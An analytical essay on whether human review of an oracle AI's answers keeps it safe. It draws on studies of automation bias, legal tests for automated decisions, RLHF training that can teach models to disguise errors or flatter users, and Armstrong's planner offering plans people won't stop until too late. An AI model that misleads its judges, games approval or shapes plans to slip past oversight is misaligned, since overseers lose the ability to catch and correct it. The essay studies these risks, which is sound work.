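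The reply that human judgment screens out bad answers doesn't contradict the argument that an obeyed oracle is an agent, because that argument is only about people who reliably obey. The strength of the reply depends on how often real users refuse to act on answers and whether the answers they refuse are the bad ones, which are both partly questions of fact.

A person judges an oracle's answers only if their refusals depend on the quality of the answers, so that they refuse bad ones more often than good ones. Being able to refuse isn't enough, since a motor with a loose wire also fails to carry out some of its commands.

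### A pharmacist and a hundred recommendations

Imagine a hospital pharmacist who asks an oracle for 100 dose recommendations, 10 of which are dangerous. The pharmacist catches 60 percent of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the good ones, and so acts on 4 bad recommendations and 81 good ones. The share of bad ones among those acted on is

4 / (4 + 81) = 4.7 percent

compared with 10 percent for someone who always obeys. The checking removes rather more than half of the danger and costs nine good recommendations.

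Now make the bad recommendations more persuasive, perhaps by adding a fluent explanation and a reference to a medical journal, so that the pharmacist catches only 20 percent of them. The share becomes

8 / (8 + 81) = 9.0 percent

The pharmacist can refuse recommendations as before and still rejects 11 in every hundred, but the result is nearly as bad as accepting every one.

In general, if b is the share of answers that are bad, c is the share of bad answers the person catches and f is the share of good answers the person wrongly rejects, then

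share of bad answers acted on = b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

When a person is as likely to reject a good answer as a bad one, their screening doesn't change the share of bad answers among those they carry out. If 10 percent of an oracle's recommendations are bad, and somebody who distrusts computers throws away every second one without reading it, about 10 percent of those they carry out will still be bad.

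The model treats all bad answers alike, so a pharmacist who catches nine trivial errors and misses one fatal dose has a catch rate of 90 percent. It also assumes the oracle gets only one attempt. Suppose the pharmacist rejects a bad answer, asks again, and gets the same advice in different words. If the chance of catching it is 60 percent each time, the chance of catching it three times in a row is 0.6³, or about 22 percent. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a pharmacist who has just spotted an error will probably recognize it again, but a veto still offers less protection in a long conversation than for a single answer.

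### How often people catch a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, came close to measuring both of the pharmacist's rates in real people, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

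In one experiment, 359 people in a laboratory each tried seven puzzles. About two-thirds could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always confidently and with a short explanation. Those with access opened the chatbot for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 93 percent of the time and wrong ones 80 percent of the time.

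They therefore caught 20 percent of the wrong answers, the same rate as the pharmacist facing persuasive wrong answers, and rejected 7 percent of the right ones. At these rates, if 10 percent of all the answers were wrong, 8.7 percent of the answers acted on would be wrong.

In an experiment by Shaw and Nave, people without a chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those who had one solved 71 percent when it was right and 32 percent when it was wrong, so a wrong answer left them worse off than no answer. People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for people who worked alone. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. It is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, but they use the new term for a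 broader habit in which people stop reasoning about the problem altogether.

The same figures can also support using the chatbot. If it is right about a share q of the puzzles, people who have it should solve about 32 + 39q percent of them. That is more than the 46 percent they solve alone when q is above roughly 36 percent, so even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised the average slightly. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports Shaw's view that AI can improve judgment in many settings and that the problem is knowing when it does. Shaw also called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map".

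A pharmacist might do better than these participants, because a dangerous dose often looks odd to a professional, while the wrong answers to these puzzles look natural to nearly everyone. But about half the answers the participants saw were wrong, and someone who sees one wrong answer in a thousand has much less reason to stay alert.

### Advice that people follow at home

People's behavior outside the laboratory is harder to measure. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK population. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76 percent of those who had discussed a problem reported following the model's advice, compared with 60 percent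 of the control group. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the figure from 74 to 78 percent.

These high rates don't show that people fail to screen out bad answers, because almost all the advice was harmless and a careful judge would also accept most of it. Software flagged possibly harmful messages and had the model replace them before participants could read them. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09 percent of all messages might have done harm. The trial therefore provides some evidence about how often people accept good answers but hardly any about how often they catch bad ones. It also relies on participants' own reports of what they did.

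More worryingly, people didn't follow advice noticeably less when more was at stake. More than 60 percent followed advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes, meaning that it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. People screening advice would presumably be pickier about leaving a job than about going to bed earlier. They may have thought harder about the big decisions and still agreed with the model, but we can't tell from the trial. A few weeks later, people who had followed the advice had about the same well-being as the control group.

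There is also evidence that people reject bad advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice, and people seldom adopted the badly justified advice. They did screen the advice, but by its justification, so a bad recommendation with a good argument would get through. Language models are particularly good at producing fluent arguments.

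Other people are suspicious of AI in general. Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* describes a pilot study on computer security in which people trusted identical advice less when they believed it came from an AI rather than a human adviser. Unlike the participants who turned down badly justified advice, they were reacting to the label, so they would presumably reject more good advice as well as more bad. That makes an oracle less influential, but it doesn't make the advice people accept any safer.

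### Doctors, programmers and tired reviewers

Experts also sometimes rely on AI too much, even though they can compare an answer with what they already know and so should catch more bad ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites several studies in which this happened, especially when experts worked just outside their own field. A typical case is an experienced programmer using a coding agent in an unfamiliar language. Programmers who supervise these agents also take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

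Supervising a machine can also make people worse at supervising it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think this now applies to AI agents. Users who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention. Shaw and Nave mention similar findings from medicine, where doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI during endoscopies became worse at diagnosing without it. So a pharmacist's catch rate may start at 60 percent and then fall.

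When a patient has consulted an AI and the doctor has not, the doctor can also act as a second judge of its advice. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot. Doctors found these patients easier to talk to and better at describing their symptoms. But the results suggest that such chatbots don't automatically change how doctors practice, at least when few patients use them, as in the experiment. The chatbot could influence treatment only through what patients knew and asked for, so an unreceptive doctor could block that influence.

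This is the best evidence here for the reply, since the second judge had independent training and no attachment to the chatbot's answer. But patients with the chatbot became more critical of the doctor, not of it. They were less satisfied with their care and less inclined to follow medical advice.

### What makes people check more carefully

Shaw and Nave's third experiment tested whether people would catch more wrong answers if they had a reason to. It had 450 participants. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. The table combines their results with the pharmacist's 10 bad recommendations in every hundred:

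| | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers among those acted on, if 10 in 100 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 20 percent | 12 percent | 9.2 percent |
| Payment and feedback | 42 percent | 8 percent | 6.5 percent |

This is a considerable improvement. People rejected more of the wrong answers and fewer of the right ones, so they were telling them apart and hadn't just become more suspicious. But they still followed 58 percent of the wrong answers. The experiment also introduced payment and feedback together, so it can't show which helped. If it was mainly the feedback, the result will be hard to reproduce at work. A pharmacist may not learn for days that a dose was wrong, and someone who takes an oracle's advice about a career may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

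The way a program presents its advice matters too. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States worked through four scenarios that usually produce biased decisions, such as continuing with a project because of the money already spent on it. Some participants had no AI, some could click for its advice, some saw the advice automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect on their decision. The AI could make people less biased, but how much it helped depended on its design and the type of bias.

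Mitchell and colleagues collect many other ideas for keeping reviewers alert. Reviewers could write down their own decision before they see the AI's. They could take turns, take breaks and regularly do the work without help. Nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. Organizations could also plant known errors among the AI's outputs and count how many the reviewers catch.

Planting errors is especially useful because it measures the catch rate directly. If a hospital plants 20 wrong doses and the pharmacist catches 12, the estimate is 60 percent, although with so few errors the true rate could easily be 40 or 80. But the planted errors are all ones somebody thought of, so a high score on misplaced decimal points doesn't mean that the pharmacist would notice a kind of mistake that nobody at the hospital has ever seen.

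Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that users dislike designs that stop them from relying on AI too much. A company that sells an oracle therefore has some reason to leave these designs out. Its customers also have reasons to remove the person altogether.

### When advice has become the decision

Whether people judge an oracle's answers or merely approve them also matters for regulating oracles. Steve's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* proposes a simple rule that the most advanced AI systems may only output pixels onto a screen. Outside inspectors would have at least some chance of verifying compliance, whereas nobody knows how to draw a clear line between safe and unsafe agents. A commenter answered that people who remain "technically in the loop" may not make much difference in practice. Steve later added a note that the post has errors and is out of date, but the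 exchange still raises the practical question of how much a person who formally makes a decision must contribute before it is really theirs.

Courts and regulators have had to answer this question for much simpler software. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay loans and sends the scores to lenders. European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A loan applicant who was turned down after receiving a poor score asked SCHUFA to explain it. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and made an argument very close to the defense of oracles, that it merely supplied information and the lender made the decision.

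In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument that only the lender makes a decision. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score and the lender wouldn't be able to.

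By this test, whether a score counts as a decision depends on what its recipient does with it. The same score could be a decision at one bank but only advice at another that looks into each applicant's income and often overrules the score.

Under American law, software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device, and so avoids regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Congress wrote this criterion into law in 2016. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance to be more lenient toward software that offers a single recommendation where only one is medically appropriate, but clinicians must still be able to review the reasons for it.

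The European test concerns what the recipient does, while the American one concerns what the software allows a clinician to do. A dose calculator that displays the patient's weight, kidney function and the relevant guideline could meet the FDA's criterion even if the pharmacist never reads any of it. A lender that never departs from a credit score would be drawing strongly on it under the European test, however clearly the credit agency explained the calculation. The European test is more relevant to an oracle whose user obeys it, because that user may be able to check the answers and still not do so.

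Both tests determine who has to follow which rules, not whether the software has goals. The Court could treat a credit score as a decision even if it came from a fixed formula with no goals. A medical program could show its reasons in full even if its developers had trained it to choose whichever reasons sell the most tablets.

### Answers selected to pass the judge

So far the bad recommendations have been accidents, and the pharmacist's ability to catch them has not depended on how the oracle came to make them. Approval training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), changes this. Developers show people several answers to the same question and record which ones they prefer. They then train a second model to predict these preferences, and adjust the model that wrote the answers until the second model predicts that people will like what it writes.

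This method rewards answers that the judge approves. It is useful because the judge usually approves good answers, but a bad answer that the judge doesn't recognize as bad gets the same reward as a good one.

To see what this can do to screening, divide the pharmacist's 10 bad recommendations into six with obvious errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, and four with subtle ones, such as a rare interaction between two drugs. The pharmacist catches all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. If developers train the oracle on the pharmacist's verdicts, it will make fewer obvious errors. Say that four of the six disappear. The oracle could have learned to give the correct dose in those cases, or to give a wrong dose that looks right:

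| | Bad answers | Bad answers caught | Bad answers acted on | Share of bad answers among those acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4.7 percent |
| Training corrects four obvious errors | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 percent |
| Training disguises four obvious errors | 10 | 2 | 8 | 9.0 percent |

After either kind of training, the pharmacist catches two bad recommendations in every hundred instead of six, and would probably conclude that the oracle had improved. But if the training has disguised the errors, twice as many dangerous doses now reach patients. The pharmacist's verdicts look the same in both cases, so only someone who knows the correct doses can tell which has happened.

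### An experiment and its repair

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models to give answers that people approve of. The researchers knew the correct answers, and they paid people to judge the models' work. For one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story. For another, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. After the training, people approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct.

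In one version of the story task, people caught 59 percent of the wrong answers before the models' training and only 35 percent afterwards. Without being asked to mislead anyone, the models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence from the story, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were hard to read. This looked like a clear case of training that disguises errors.

The result has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the stories so short that at least 86 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted people's approval hadn't seen the stories at all. The model answering the questions could therefore learn only to sound right, because it lacked the information to learn to be right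 and the approval model couldn't penalize it for wrong answers.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three setups with full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the models no longer gained approval at the expense of accuracy. In the table's terms, the repaired training corrected errors. They didn't repeat the part with human judges or rerun the other two setups, although they found that the original training had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They still accept that training on people's reactions creates an incentive to mislead, and write that misleading behavior has already appeared in products trained on users' ratings.

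The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about how developers normally train models. But it illustrates what can happen when the judge can't see the facts that would expose a wrong answer. People who ask an oracle for a plan too complex to check are in much the same position as the model that hadn't read the stories.

### Agreeing with the user

One way to pass a judge is to agree with them. Researchers call this sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when approval training increases it. In a simplified version of their result, a model agrees with a user's false belief with probability p before training. Agreeing earns g more reward than correcting the user, and β measures how hard the training pushes toward higher reward. After training, the probability of agreeing is

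p′ = p × e^(βg) / (p × e^(βg) + 1 − p)

If p is 30 percent, agreement rises to 54 percent when βg is 1 and to 76 percent when βg is 2. If raters prefer corrections and βg is −1, it falls to 14 percent. The training therefore exaggerates whatever preference the raters have, rather than favoring flattery in itself. A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs to begin with changes much less. If p is 1 percent, a βg of 1 raises agreement only to 2.7 percent. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common. They also derived a penalty for agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic.

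Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that approval training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy in practice. They studied three small models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training, and gave each copy three tests of sycophancy. One test measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user objected. Approval training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before approval training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example conversations, they were already at least 92 percent as sycophantic as they were afterward.

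*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation for why studies disagree. How often a model changes its answer depends on how strongly it favored that answer initially and how much the user's claim shifts it. Later training affects the initial preference far more than the size of the shift.

These findings suggest that approval training is less harmful than many people had assumed, at least in small models. They are less reassuring for users, who get an agreeable answer whichever stage of training produced it. The findings also cover only agreement, and people can accept bad answers for other reasons. For example, the pharmacist with the subtle errors had no opinion for the oracle to agree with.

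The judges can also get worse as training goes on. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and the next model produces smoother summaries that are easier to approve. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the high ratings that Claude's users gave to potentially disempowering conversations are consistent with it.

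### Plans that nobody wants to stop

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong considered a superintelligent planner that summarizes its plans for people, who then choose one. They need summaries because a plan might be a long series of computer commands that nobody could judge directly. If a good summary is one that people will later agree was good, a plan to kill everyone could score well when summarized as "cure all humans", and so could a plan to rewire people's minds until they agree.

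People couldn't ensure that an oracle's summary of a plan is accurate by comparing several summaries and picking the best, because they wouldn't know the plan being summarized. They could practice on toy problems where they do know the plan, but that wouldn't guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect the whole world.

Armstrong also argued that people's power to refuse would influence which plans the planner offered. A plan that told people to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude would fail, because people would become suspicious after the first few murders and stop. A planner that took this into account would prefer plans that people don't want to stop until it is too late.

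One commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that a planner that considers how people will react might also produce more reasonable plans, since there is no point in proposing to kill all humans if the operators will refuse. Armstrong and the commenter describe the same two possibilities as the pharmacist's table. Pressure to get past a judge improves the plans if the judge can recognize a bad one, and otherwise it makes bad plans look acceptable. For plans of superhuman complexity, Armstrong's expectation seems more likely.

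Another commenter objected that a tool need not take people's reactions into account, much like the planning oracle, which plans as if people will obey. But this defense depends on how the tool selects its answers, so it would work equally well if the user couldn't reject them.

### What a veto leaves unchanged

Suppose the pharmacist catches every dangerous recommendation. A patient needs a drug for high blood pressure, and three equally safe and effective drugs cost $5, $20 and $90 a month. An oracle that selects its answers for truth reports that all three work equally well. Another program, trained to increase the drug manufacturer's profits, recommends the $90 one. The pharmacist has no medical reason to refuse, so this patient and the next both get the expensive drug.

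The veto is still valuable. If a poisonous drug had been even more profitable, the program might have recommended it, and the pharmacist would have stopped it. A person with good judgment limits what the person and the program do together, so the pair doesn't simply carry out the program's policy, as it would if the person always obeyed. This may be enough to prevent the worst outcomes.

But the program's answers are still selected for profit, and the pharmacist's refusals could affect this selection only if the developers used them for training. The program would then learn to recommend whatever earns the most money among the things this pharmacist will accept.
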